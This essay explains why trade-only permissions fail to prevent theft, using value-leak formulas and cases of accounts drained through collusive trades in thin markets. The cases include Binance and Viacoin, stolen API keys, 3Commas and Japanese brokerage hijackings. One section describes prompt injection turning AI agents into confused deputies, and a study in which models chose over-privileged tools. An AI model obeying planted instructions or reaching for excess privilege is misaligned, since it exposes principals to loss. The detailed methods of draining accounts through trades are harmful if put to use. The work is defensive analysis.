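# Why least-privilege permissions fail when allowed actions can transfer value

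## What least privilege assumes about dangerous actions

A permission is a record that a program or person may carry out an action, such as reading a file, deleting it or placing an order. The system checks each request against these records and refuses any they do not cover. Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. It is one of the oldest rules in computer security, and engineers still apply it early when they give work to a program they do not fully trust.

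Least privilege works poorly for permissions to trade, set prices or buy. A program that is allowed to buy can also overpay, and the excess goes to the seller. A person can therefore lose money through the program even without giving it any permission to send money.

Two terms from the law of agency are useful for describing this. The principal is the person or organisation whose money is at stake and who granted the permission. The agent is the program or person that acts for the principal, and an AI agent is one that an AI model runs. (Computer security has its own use of "principal", for whatever entity in the system holds the authorizations. In that sense a trading program is itself a principal.)

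### The rule, and a case where it works

The standard wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which states that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because only the programs that held a misused privilege need an audit. Another principle in the paper makes refusal the default, so a designer has to justify each grant of access.

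In one example, an airline lets a reservation clerk make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline keeps the list from the clerk so that a police request for it has to go through the right manager. The clerk never needs the list, so the restriction doesn't interfere with the clerk's work.

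A backup program is an even simpler case. It copies files every night to a separate store, so it needs to read the files and write to the store, but not to delete or change the originals. If an administrator grants only the two rights it needs, neither a bug in the program nor an intruder who takes it over can use those rights to erase the originals. An intruder might still read them, so the administrator also has to consider where the copies can go.

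### The hidden assumption

The backup program is safe in this respect because deleting is a separately named action that its task does not include. In general, let N be the set of actions a task needs and D the set of dangerous ones. Least privilege grants only the actions in N, so if N and D do not overlap, it protects the principal from everything in D.

That reasoning assumes that someone could go through the available actions and list the dangerous ones as D. The assumption is that harm belongs to identifiable actions, so removing those actions removes the harm. Harm can be described more generally as a function h(a, x, s), where a is the action, x is the details the caller fills in, and s is the state of the world at that moment. Least privilege assumes that h depends entirely, or almost entirely, on a. This holds well enough for the backup program, because reading a file leaves it intact,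 whichever file it is and whenever the program reads it.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote of limiting damage and did not claim that the assumption always holds. They knew that a rule could depend on more than an action's name. They described finer controls, such as allowing access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four, or allowing access only to the salaries in a file that are below $15,000. Their wording does not rule out a privilege as fine as "may buy at a fair price", but enforcing it would require a system to determine the fair price when the order arrives, which file systems have never had to do.

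Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) shows that harm can pass through an action that nobody can remove. Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program would not leak the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the owner must receive a bill, and the program can encode information in it. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's format would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Eliminating the leak takes stronger measures, such as letting the customer determine what the bill contains, as a purchase order does in industry. The equivalent in trading would be for the principal to dictate the price of every order, which would take back much of the decision the principal meant to delegate.

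### How crypto exchanges divide the rights

Cryptocurrency exchanges are unusually explicit in applying least privilege to money. An exchange holds its customers' coins and cash and matches their orders to buy and sell. Many customers let outside software trade for them. To allow this, the exchange issues an API key, a pair of codes that the software uses to sign its requests, and the customer chooses what the key may do. *How cybercriminals abuse API keys to steal millions* (Paganini, 2021) describes three usual classes of permission: to read the account's data, to trade, and to withdraw funds to another location. A key that can trade but not withdraw has a trade-only permission.

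The exchanges' documents follow this division closely. Kraken's *API key permissions* lists the rights for each kind of use, and the list for automated trading leaves out the right to withdraw. In Coinbase's *Advanced Trade Scope & Permissions*, a key needs only the "trade" right to place an order but needs the stronger "transfer" right to move funds between portfolios. According to Binance's *Quick Start*, a new key can only read, and the owner must change the key's settings by hand before it can withdraw.

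| Exchange | Read | Trade | Move funds |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Kraken | Query Funds, Query Open Orders & Trades | Create & Modify Orders, Cancel/Close Orders | Withdraw Funds |
| Coinbase | View | Trade | Transfer |
| Binance | Enable Reading | Enable Spot & Margin Trading | Withdrawals, off by default |

Binance restricts withdrawals most tightly. A key can be used to withdraw funds only if it is limited to a fixed list of network addresses (Binance, 2018, revised March 2025). The exchange has since restricted trading too. Under *Updates to API Key Permission Rules* (2021), a key without such a list loses the right to trade after 90 days. Since January 2023, Binance-generated keys without a list have been read-only by default. These measures limit who can use a key, but not which trades a program makes from an approved address.

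### Why "trade but not withdraw" sounds like "cannot steal"

Companies that sell trading software tell customers that their funds are safe if an API key does not allow withdrawals. Cryptohopper runs automated trading for its customers, and Darby's *Is Cryptohopper safe to use?* says that because the company cannot withdraw funds, even after a data breach "it's still impossible for hackers to access your funds". Darby's *Why should the withdrawal permission be disabled when creating API Key?* also promises that the funds stay safely on the exchange in the worst case. Bitsgap, which also sells trading software, calls it safe to share a key "designated solely for trading". Kraken is more careful and recommends the fewest permissions for every key, but its one boxed warning of "a direct financial risk" is about keys that can withdraw.

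The belief that blocking withdrawals blocks theft would be reasonable if every trade happened at the market price. Such a trade swaps one asset for another of about equal value, so apart from fees the account is worth what it was before. Its value could then fall only if the market moved against it or someone withdrew funds. The assumption about price is so ordinary that people do not notice they are relying on it.

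Without the premise, the assurances can be literally true and still mislead, because the coins may stay on the exchange but in somebody else's account. CCXT's *How trading bots get drained*, by the makers of a software library that connects trading programs to exchanges, acknowledges more of the danger but still understates it. It says a thief without withdrawal rights can at most make "weird trades — bad, bounded, and reversible by revoking the key". Revoking the key stops further trades but does not undo those already made. "Bounded" is fair if the owner follows CCXT's advice to keep only a couple of weeks' trading capital in a separate sub-account; otherwise, everything the key can trade with is at risk. In 2021, researchers at the news site CyberNews reported that criminals were emptying accounts using keys that could not withdraw.

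### One order, a purchase or a gift

Judging a trade requires two more terms: the counterparty, which is whoever takes the other side, and the reference price, which is an independent estimate of what the traded item is worth.

Suppose an agent may trade with $10,000 of the principal's money, and a certain token has a reference price of $1. If the agent buys 1,000 tokens at $1 each, the principal spends $1,000 and owns $1,000 worth of tokens. If it buys them at $10 each, the principal spends all $10,000 for the same $1,000 worth of tokens, which transfers $9,000 to the seller. Both are the same kind of order under the same permission, and they differ only in price.

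The choice of asset also matters. In a busy market, the second order would rarely cost that much because cheaper sellers would fill it first, but for a token that almost nobody trades, the seller asking $10 may be the only one. The principal loses $9,000 whoever the seller is, but the trade is a terrible bargain if the seller is a stranger and theft if the seller is working with whoever controls the agent.

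This problem arose in tax law long before it arose in computer security. A parent might try to avoid gift tax by selling a child a $500,000 house for $200,000. The Internal Revenue Code's *Sec. 2512 Valuation of gifts* treats the $300,000 shortfall as a gift. The accompanying regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfers for insufficient consideration* (2013), exempts a transfer made in the ordinary course of business if it is genuine, at arm's length and free of any intent to give, so a shopkeeper who strikes a poor deal with a stranger has made no gift. To tell a gift from a sale, whatever the parties call it, the authorities need to know the property's value, the price and something about the parties' relationship, none of which an exchange considers when it checks a key's permissions.

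Least privilege cannot help by withholding the dangerous action, because that action, placing an order, is the whole task. In the earlier notation, placing an order belongs to both N and D.

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority, which helps show how money can leave a system despite limits on permissions. A permission is an action that a program may perform directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those that run through other programs' permitted behaviour. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice is willing to send Bob copies, then Bob has authority to read the file without permission. Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether the 1975 principle of least privilege calls for the least permission or the least authority, and saw an enormous difference between the two.

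A trade-only key gives its holder more authority than its narrow permission suggests. The holder cannot withdraw from the principal's account, but can make trades that transfer value to a counterparty, which is entitled to withdraw it from its own account. Each step passes its check, but together they have the effect of the withdrawal that the principal refused to allow.

### Failures that resemble this one

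Permissions fail in other ways that are easy to confuse with this one and that have different remedies.

Often the grant is too broad. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game. On ordinary operating systems, it runs with all of the user's authority and could search the user's email. AI agents add to the problem because they choose among tools and can pick one with more privilege than the task needs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* One task was to record an employee's new manager. Three of the available tools used the normal personnel system, and three others bypassed it, one of them with master credentials for every company directory. Any of the six could do the job, but models often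 picked a more powerful tool than they needed. Labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points.

Working out the right grant is also harder for an AI agent than for an ordinary app. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that an app has a fixed purpose and its developer can list its permissions in advance, whereas an agent receives its task as a sentence, and the next sentence may change it. An agent told to comment on one numbered item in a bug tracker should be able to open that item, write in its comment box and do nothing else. Working out such a narrow grant is hard, but it would make the commenting agent fairly safe. An equally narrow grant for a trading agent would leave more risk, because it must still allow the agent to trade.

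Theft is simpler when the stolen key has withdrawal rights, because the thief can use it to send the funds away. The exchanges' standard advice to switch withdrawals off is correct here, since it prevents such withdrawals.

*The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 paper, gave the 'confused deputy' problem its name. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, permission to write files in the compiler's home directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output destroyed the billing records.

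Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose, so an attempt to open the billing file on the user's authority would fail. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no token for the billing file cannot direct output there.

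The same pattern occurs in AI agents. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call them confused deputies by construction, because they act on text that an adversary may have written. In the usual attack, prompt injection, someone plants instructions where the model will read them, such as in an email or on a web page, and the model follows them with the principal's permissions. Iyer and Babu's defence withholds high-risk tools from the agent until the task requires them and trusted evidence shows that the principal has authorized their use. They list "bad arguments to an authorized tool" among the things this defence does not prevent, and an absurd price is one such argument.

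A ruinous trade may therefore begin with a confused deputy. A planted message persuades an AI agent to buy a worthless token, much as a file name misdirected the compiler. But the harm comes from the value leak, the money that the principal loses to others through trades at prices worse than the reference price, and a leak can happen without a confused deputy. A thief with a stolen key can cause one, and so can a dishonest human broker or a bug in a pricing formula. Hardy's remedy works because the user never had the right to overwrite the billing file, so checking the request against the proper authority blocks it. But the principal in a trading account does have the right to buy a token at ten times its worth and has passed that right on to the agent, so even a perfect check would allow the order.

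## How a permitted trade moves money to someone else

If the principal buys q units at price p when the reference price is v, the principal loses q(p − v). On a sale, the loss is q(v − p). A negative result is a gain. The total value leak is the sum of these amounts over all trades.

Fund managers and brokers use the same formula to measure ordinary trading costs. Hasbrouck (2018), in *Trading/transaction cost analysis (TCA)*, calls it by its standard name, implementation shortfall, a term from a 1988 paper by Andre Perold. These costs are usually small. In one of Hasbrouck's examples, a buyer of 10,000 shares pays 3.2 cents a share above the reference price, or $320 on a purchase of about $200,000.

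### A purchase that moves $9,000

In the earlier example, the principal paid $10 each for 1,000 coins with a reference price of $1. The formula gives 1,000 × ($10 − $1) = $9,000. The two accounts change as follows.

| | Before the trade | After the trade | Change |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Principal | $10,000 in cash | Coins worth $1,000 | −$9,000 |
| Seller | Coins worth $1,000 | $10,000 in cash | +$9,000 |

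The two accounts together hold $11,000 before and after. Apart from fees, the principal's loss is exactly the seller's gain, although nobody withdrew anything.

Slippage here is the same loss expressed as a share of the value the principal hands over. For purchases on crypto exchanges, *Liquidity Demographics for Crypto Asset Trading*, by Polizu, de la Mata and colleagues, compares the number of tokens a buyer expected with the number received. At the reference price, $10,000 should have bought 10,000 coins. It bought 1,000, so the slippage is 90%.

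### Why a thin market lets the seller set the price

For each asset, most exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell. Each offer has a quantity and a limit price, the worst price its owner will accept. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and traders often use the midpoint as the reference price. When someone sends an order to buy immediately, the exchange fills it from the lowest offer to sell, then the next lowest, until it has filled the order or reached any limit the buyer set.

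In Hasbrouck's example, the bid is $20.02 and the ask is $20.05, so the midpoint is $20.035. A buyer of 10,000 shares gets 3,000 at $20.05, 2,000 at $20.06 and 5,000 at $20.08, for an average of $20.067. The order has used up the cheapest offers, so the next buyer faces a higher ask. This is price impact, the movement in price that a trader's own order causes. Traders say that such an order "walked the order book" (*Limit Order Book Simulations*, 2024).

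How far an order moves the price depends on how many offers are waiting. Polizu and colleagues found roughly $15 million of orders within 1% of the midpoint in Binance's main bitcoin market, where a $10,000 order would barely move the price. *Liquidity Crisis, Granularity of the Order Book and Price Fluctuations* (2009) explains that offers in a thin market are few and far apart, so even a small order can move the price a long way.

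Researchers have also measured how impact grows with size. On average it rises with roughly the square root of the order. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, reviews earlier estimates that cluster around this value, and Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, found the same pattern in 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The law is

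I = cσ√(Q/V),

where I is the impact, σ is the asset's usual daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the market's daily volume and c is a constant. (Vasaikar's estimate of c was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias.) A $10,000 order is a hundred-thousandth of the volume in a market that trades $1 billion a day, and a quarter of the volume in one that trades $40,000 a day. If the two assets are equally volatile, the formula makes the impact about 158 times as large in the smaller market. But the law describes averages, mostly for large stock orders that traders execute in pieces. It is a poor guide to a single order that consumes a token's whole book, and there it is better to look at the book itself.

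Suppose honest sellers of the $1 coin offer only 100 at $1.05 and 100 at $1.20, and a colluder offers 1,000 at $10. An order to spend $10,000 buys all the honest sellers' coins for $225, then spends the other $9,775 on the colluder's. The account ends up with 1,177.5 coins worth $1,177.50, a loss of $8,822.50, and all but $25 of that went to the colluder. The colluder could even have charged $50 a coin, because no other seller was left.

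In some crypto markets, traders exchange tokens with a pool of two tokens instead of using an order book, and a formula sets the price from the amounts in the pool. In a common version, the product of the two amounts stays constant, apart from fees. If the pool holds x of one token and y of the other, a trader who pays in d of the first receives yd/(x + d) of the second, which can never exceed y, however large d is.

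On March 12, 2026, a trader used the website of Aave, a crypto lending service, to exchange $50.4 million of a dollar-pegged token for Aave's own token, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026). The software sent the order through a pool that held about $73,000. Such a pool normally holds equal values of its two tokens, so it had about $36,500 worth of Aave tokens. Under the pool's pricing formula, the trader should have received nearly all of them, worth about $36,470, and actually received about $36,000 worth.

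### When bystanders take part of the loss

The same transfer works with a sale. Whoever controls the agent has it sell at a very low price, while a colluder waits with an offer to buy. This is difficult for the colluder because anyone else on the exchange can buy at that price too.

Suppose the agent sells assets worth $10,000 at half their reference price. The principal receives $5,000 and loses $5,000. Bystanders buy a fifth of the assets, paying $1,000 for $2,000 worth, and gain $1,000. The colluder pays $4,000 for the remaining $8,000 worth and gains $4,000. In general, if the principal loses L and bystanders take a fraction b of the trade at the same price, the colluder gains (1 − b)L. A fifth is realistic, since Paganini gives about 20% as the most that bystanders' trading programs usually buy. Competition from bystanders reduces the colluder's gain without reducing the principal's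 loss.

Sometimes the whole gain from a bad trade goes to bystanders. During a crash in October 2025, the prices of several tokens on Binance fell almost to zero while they still traded much higher on other exchanges. Shome (2025), in *Binance Blames “Display Issue” Behind Altcoin Crash to $0*, quotes the exchange's explanation that buyers had disappeared and sales went through against old limit orders, some from 2019. People who had probably forgotten their orders bought tokens from strangers for far less than they were worth elsewhere.

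Strangers also profited from the $50 million swap. It left the pool with far too much of one token, which the next trader could buy very cheaply. The Block reported that Titan Builder, which assembles transactions into blocks for Ethereum, extracted about $34 million, and that an automated trader made another $9.9 million.

### What a deliberate theft requires

A thief can steal through a badly priced trade only with discretion over the price, the asset or the timing. A colluder must also be likely to end up on the other side of the trade, and must have a way to take the proceeds out.

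Jon Ruggles had all of this at Delta Air Lines, where he developed the fuel-hedging strategies and executed the trades, according to Fox Business' *CFTC Orders Former Delta Executive Jon Ruggles To Pay $5.25 Million*. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, described the scheme in its 2016 order *In the Matter of Jon P. Ruggles*. Ruggles would typically open a position in an account in his wife's name, then place a limit order there to close it at a profitable price that the market was not yet offering. He then placed an order for Delta on the opposite side of that limit order. Sometimes Delta's order used up strangers' better offers before reaching his, as in the example of the $10 coin.

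The CFTC found that he did this on 71 days in 2012 and made at least $3.5 million. The profits arrived in accounts he controlled, so he could easily withdraw them. He settled without admitting or denying the findings. In a separate case, the exchange's disciplinary panel counted 82 instances and $3.3 million in profit, and found that he had "repeatedly abused his trading discretion", according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2016).

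Taking away his discretion would have stopped him, but discretion is often what an employer pays a trader for. Hasbrouck describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose manager decides one morning to buy Microsoft shares and a few days later to sell them. The fund's trader chooses when to trade on each day, buying at $65.49 and selling at $65.80 for a gain of 31 cents a share. If the fund had required trades at the opening price, it would have bought at about $66.30, sold at about $65.60 and lost 70 cents a share. The trader may just have been lucky. A strict price limit can also lose the fund a profit. In another of Hasbrouck's examples, a buyer insists on $95.00 when sellers want $95.10. The order never fills and the share ends the day at $100, so the buyer misses a $5 gain by trying to save ten cents.

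Enzyme, which makes software for running crypto funds, restricts who fund managers can trade with. Its *Known Risks & Mitigations* warns that a malicious manager could drain a fund by selling its assets to himself for nothing. Enzyme therefore stopped managers from trading on an open order book. They can accept offers from approved partners, but can trade with anonymous parties only through automated pools, at the best price those pools have. As a result, an honest manager has to turn down a better offer from anyone Enzyme has not approved. The best pool price may also be terrible if every available pool is small.

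Stopping the withdrawal is harder for the principal, because the proceeds are in someone else's account. An exchange could delay all withdrawals by three days to leave time for complaints, but a firm that moves $1 million a day between exchanges would need about $3 million of extra capital to keep operating. Courts and exchanges can also recover money afterwards. The panel was able to order Ruggles to give up $2.8 million because investigators knew who he was and could trace the trades to him.

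### Why one trade rarely proves intent

The formula uses a quantity, a price and a reference price, none of which shows what anyone intended. Theft, incompetence and bad luck can therefore produce identical entries in an account's history.

The $50 million swap looked so absurd that some observers took it for money laundering, with the trader secretly paying an accomplice. DL News' *Bungled $50m Aave trade highly unlikely to be money laundering, experts say* reported that experts disagreed. The stronger of two arguments from 0xngmi, the pseudonymous head of the data site DefiLlama, is that Titan kept most of the money, so a launderer would have needed Titan, a well-known company, as an accomplice. 0xngmi also argued that the transaction had gone through a public queue where anyone could compete for the money. This argument is weaker because CoW Swap, the service that handled the trade, said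 the transaction went out through a private channel and may then have leaked. If it did leak, its exposure reveals little about the trader's intentions.

The trader had also ticked a box accepting a possible loss of 100%, under a warning of a 99.9% price impact. The trader seems to have been careless, but the software made the result worse. yyctrader explains in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss* that an outdated setting had rejected quotes worth $5 million to $6 million. Even with those quotes, the trader would have lost about 90%.

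An earlier case gave more reason for suspicion. FXStreet's *DeFi user loses over 700K USDC in a sandwich attack* (2025) reports that someone exchanged 732,583 USDC for 18,636 USDT in six trades in March 2025. Both tokens are meant to be worth a dollar, so the trades lost about 97% of the value. Commentators quoted by Ledger Insights suspected laundering because some of the wallets had only ever made one transaction and the funds had come from addresses resembling mixers, which are services that hide where coins came from. They also doubted that such a sophisticated trader would make such a basic mistake. These grounds for suspicion are reasonable, but almost all of them come from outside the trades themselves.

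Repeated matches are better evidence than a single one. Ruggles might have explained one match between his wife's account and his employer's as bad luck, but he could hardly have explained 71 days of them that way. Exchange investigators also look at trades in pairs. CME Group's *Illegal Money Passing Between Accounts* (2011) bans prearranged trades meant to move funds between accounts, and says its staff will review paired trades in which the same two parties buy and then sell back. If one account buys a contract from another at $105 and sells it back at $100, either price might look ordinary by itself, but together the trades move $5 from the first account to the second and leave both with the same contracts as before.

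### Losses at the trade and losses afterwards

An investigator can at least separate a bad price from a bad market. Suppose the principal buys q units at p when they are worth v, and their price later becomes w. The total loss is

q(p − w) = q(p − v) + q(v − w).

The first part, the execution loss, is the value leak. The second, the market loss, is what the principal would have lost even after paying a fair price.

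If the principal buys 1,000 coins at a fair price of $1 each and they fall to 10 cents, the whole $900 loss is a market loss. If the principal instead pays $10 each for coins worth $1, and they then fall to 80 cents, the execution loss is $9,000 and the market loss is $200. A rising market can hide the execution loss. If the coins bought at $10 rise to $12, the account shows a profit of $2,000, but buying them at the fair price would have made $11,000.

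Economists have made a similar division for the pools described above. A pool changes its price only when someone trades with it, so it keeps selling at old prices after the wider market has moved. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) calculates the resulting loss. Suppose the market price rises from $100 to $102, and a trader buys 10 units from the pool at an average of $101 and resells them at $102. The pool has lost $10 compared with an owner who sold at the market price. *Complex Markets and Mean Field Games* (2026) summarises the general result that a pool's value equals a part that rises and falls with the market, minus an accumulated trading loss that never shrinks. A market recovery may make the pool's owners richer, but it doesn't return the money that traders made from the old prices.

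The division is only as accurate as the reference price, which a thin market can also distort. Hasbrouck distinguishes the effective cost of a trade, measured against the midpoint just before it, from the realized cost, measured against the midpoint some time later. If someone buys at $10.40 when the midpoint is $10.35, and five minutes later it is $10.37, the effective cost is 5 cents and the realized cost is 3 cents. For years, the US standard was to use the midpoint five minutes after the trade. Law360's *SEC Amendments May Launch New Execution Disclosure Era* describes new reports that use five intervals, from 50 milliseconds to five minutes, and the SEC's *Extension of Compliance Date for Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2025) set the compliance date as August 1, 2026.

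A price recorded after a trade can be a badly misleading measure of a value leak. If an agent's purchase is the only trade in a coin all day, the last recorded price that evening may still be the $10 it paid, and a monitor that uses this as the reference price will find no loss. A later price can also overstate the loss. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* describes a trade in March 2026 in which someone received 50 cents for a tiny fraction of a coin, implying a price of $4.999 billion for a whole one. A tracking website used this price to value the trader's remaining coins and displayed a profit of $2.36 million, although the two supposed victims had lost about $113 between them. An earlier price is safer, but a colluder may have moved it before the trade, so the reference price should come from a source the parties to the trade can't easily influence.

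### Discounts, refunds and suppliers

The formula also works without an exchange, for example when an employee or program sets a shop's prices, handles complaints or orders supplies.

| Permitted action | Example | Value leak |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Give a discount | Sells 100 chairs worth $80 each for $50 each | $3,000 |
| Pay a refund | Refunds $200 to a customer who is owed $40 | $160 |
| Choose a supplier | Buys 5,000 parts at $12 when an equally good supplier charges $10 | $10,000 |
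| Buy a service | Pays $90,000 for advice worth $30,000 | $60,000 |

A refund fits the formula if we treat it as buying the customer's claim, with v as the amount the customer is actually owed. If a company pays a supplier's false invoice for goods that never arrive, v is zero and the supplier gains the whole payment.

Collusion is easier for a supplier than for a trader on an exchange. The buyer's agent picks the supplier by name, so no third party can take a fifth of the deal, and the money goes straight to the supplier's bank account. The supplier can then pay the agent a kickback.

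The reference price is also harder to find. The $10 supplier is a fair comparison only if its parts are as good and arrive as soon. If they take six weeks and the $12 parts take two days, some of the extra $2 pays for speed. Advice has no order book, and two honest experts might value the same report at $30,000 and $60,000. An agent that pays $55,000 for it may have overpaid by $25,000 or paid $5,000 less than the report is worth.

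## Accounts emptied through trades alone

Thieves have taken money from other people's accounts without making a withdrawal, even on exchanges, where strangers can step into a trade. This has happened on crypto exchanges since at least 2018, and it happened on the Tokyo Stock Exchange in 2025.

### Binance and Viacoin

On March 7, 2018, some Binance customers discovered trades they had not ordered. Their smaller coins had been sold for bitcoin, and the bitcoin had been spent on Viacoin, a little-known coin. Binance (2018) explained the next day that attackers had been collecting customers' passwords since early January through phishing, luring people to a fake website that recorded what they typed. The site's address looked like binance.com except for a dot under each of two letters. The attackers then created an API key in each account that allowed trading, and waited to use the keys.

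The attackers used the keys within a single two-minute period. The hijacked accounts placed many orders to buy Viacoin at whatever price sellers were asking, which drove the price up. Meanwhile, 31 accounts that the attackers had stocked with Viacoin in advance sold it at the peak price. The attackers meant these trades to move the victims' bitcoin into the 31 accounts, and they tried to withdraw it immediately afterwards. Binance thought they had picked Viacoin because its market was thin.

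Binance did not explain why attackers who could log in to an account didn't withdraw from it. According to Tripwire, many of the victims had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A second check on withdrawals may have stopped the attackers.

Binance also gave no figure for the rise in Viacoin's price. Motherboard put it at about 9,900% in one minute, or 100 times the earlier price, after first printing 100% by mistake. One of the victims, Sushant Sarin, told the site that the account had bought Viacoin at 0.025 bitcoin a coin and that its balance had dropped from 0.55 bitcoin to 0.04. The missing 0.51 bitcoin, worth about $5,000, would have bought about 20 Viacoins at that price. If that price was close to the peak, the same coins had cost about 0.005 bitcoin, or $50, shortly before, so Sarin lost about 99% of the money spent.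 Sarin had never used an API key, which is consistent with Binance's explanation that the attackers created the keys themselves.

Binance's automatic risk system halted all withdrawals in response to the strange trading, and none of the attackers' requests went through. Binance also froze the Viacoin they had deposited, so, as Trend Micro's *Large-Scale Heist of Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance Fails* points out, the attackers ended up with less than they started with.

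Some of the victims lost money too. On the day of the attack, Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, tweeted that the exchange would reverse the irregular trades, according to CoinDesk's *'All Funds Are Safe'* (2018). But the next day, Binance said it could not reverse trades in which the attackers had used victims' bitcoin to buy coins from sellers who had nothing to do with the attack. Tripwire reports that Binance credited most of the affected users with bitcoin worth about as much as the coins they had lost.

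A freeze can recover only the colluder's share of the loss. The rest belongs to strangers who sold a coin at a good price and did nothing wrong. An exchange can repay the victim in full only by using its own money.

Binance offered the equivalent of $250,000 for information leading to the attackers' arrest and set aside $10 million for future rewards, according to Fortune's *This Crypto Exchange Is Offering a $250,000 Bounty for Hacker Tip-Offs* (2018).

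### Stolen keys for sale

By 2021, thieves were advertising this as a service. CyberNews researchers, whose report Paganini republished, found hacker forums where teams of "experienced traders" offered to empty an exchange account for anyone who supplied a stolen key. The teams claimed to extract up to 80% of the balance, which they would split with the supplier. The researchers had expected these thefts to require keys with withdrawal rights, but found none for sale.

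They then used their own Binance account to test two attacks that didn't need those rights, and both worked. In the first, the account sold its coins cheaply to a waiting colluder. In the second, which resembled the Viacoin attack, the account bought a rarely traded coin from the colluder at an inflated price.

The advertised 80% is consistent with the researchers' estimate that bystanders take up to about 20%, provided the account sells everything for almost nothing. But the 80% comes from criminals looking for business, who had reason to quote their best result. CyberNews gave no yield for its own tests. Those tests show that the methods worked on a large exchange, but not how often thieves used them or how much they made.

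The researchers also looked for keys that programmers had accidentally published in online code. The accounts behind these keys held more than $1 million in total and about $5,000 on average, which implies roughly 200 accounts. The largest held $154,000. None of the keys allowed withdrawals, in line with the exchanges' advice, but more than 90% allowed trading, which left their owners exposed to this kind of theft.

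CyberNews recommended restricting each key to known network addresses. It said this would stop most criminals, unless they could reach the control panel of the owner's trading software.

### The 3Commas keys

3Commas runs automated trading strategies on its customers' exchange accounts, using API keys that the customers provide. CryptoSlate's *On-chain data reveals Binance US, Bittrex also targeted by API attack* reports that someone took control of several users' keys, which it attributes to phishing, and used them on October 21, 2022, to steal from accounts at the exchange FTX. The thief made these accounts trade against the thief's own account in markets with few orders, and did not withdraw anything directly from the victims' accounts.

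The analysts X-explore and WuBlockchain traced the same attackers to two other exchanges. The attackers took 1,053 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from Binance US between October 13 and 17, and 301 ether from Bittrex on October 23 and 24. At Binance US they probably used the market for a coin called SYS, where average trading volume was only about $2 million.

The thefts visibly changed trading volume. At FTX, volume in the market the thief used rose a thousandfold. At Bittrex, the suspected market had been much quieter a few days before it became the exchange's second busiest. Someone who looked only at that day's volume might have thought it safe to place a large order there, but much of the volume probably came from the theft.

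CryptoSlate mentions no freeze like the one at Binance in 2018, and the theft at Bittrex was still going on when the analysts reported it. FTX offered its customers a refund, which its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, called a "one-time thing". A refund moves the loss from the customer to the exchange, but the thief still keeps the money.

X-explore partly blamed the exchanges for listing many coins and keeping them listed after most people stopped trading them. CryptoSlate doubted that exchanges could do much more about the keys, because automated trading would be useless if a person had to approve every order. That is a good argument against requiring approval for every order, but an exchange could instead refuse only orders in nearly empty markets.

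### The hijacked brokerage accounts in Japan

In Japan, the barrier to withdrawals came first. During 2020, intruders sold securities in customers' accounts and sent the proceeds, together with the customers' cash, to bank accounts the customers had not registered. In response, the Financial Futures Association of Japan, a trade body whose members include currency brokers, wrote *インターネット取引における不正アクセス等防止に向けたガイドライン* (2021), a guideline that describes these thefts and covers every stage from opening an account to withdrawing money.

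By early 2025, brokerage accounts had a reputation for safety because breaking into one seemed pointless. *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected* explains that a thief who got in and sold the shares would still need a bank account in the victim's name to collect the money.

The thieves then stopped trying to withdraw money from the victim's account. They logged in with stolen passwords, sold the customer's holdings and spent the proceeds on shares in small companies, in Japan and abroad. According to Greig in *Hackers hijack Japanese financial accounts to conduct nearly $2 billion in trades*, the thieves typically already owned the same shares and sold them once the hijacked accounts had pushed the price up. The customer was left with shares in a company they might never have heard of.

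Unlike the Viacoin attackers, these thieves did not need to sell directly to their victims, because the hijacked accounts raised the price of the thieves' shares even when they bought from strangers. Buying from strangers also made the thieves harder to identify, since every other shareholder who sold that day profited in the same way. In one stock, trading rose from an average of tens of thousands of shares a day to 4.46 million on March 26 and 3.31 million on March 27. According to *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected*, the brokers said they could not determine who had raised a price on purpose.

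### What the ¥711 billion measures

From January to October 2025 there were 9,348 cases of fraudulent trading through hijacked accounts, according to Jiji Press' *2 Chinese Arrested over Securities Account Hijacking* (2025). The figure most often cited for these thefts, about ¥711 billion, is the total value of everything the accounts sold and bought, not the amount stolen.

The regulator, the Financial Services Agency, lists sales and purchases separately in *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026). Its revised figures for the same ten months are about ¥388 billion of sales and ¥342 billion of purchases, or ¥730 billion together, so the ¥711 billion must be an earlier total of the two. The agency counts each break-in that led to trading as one case, so one case can include many orders.

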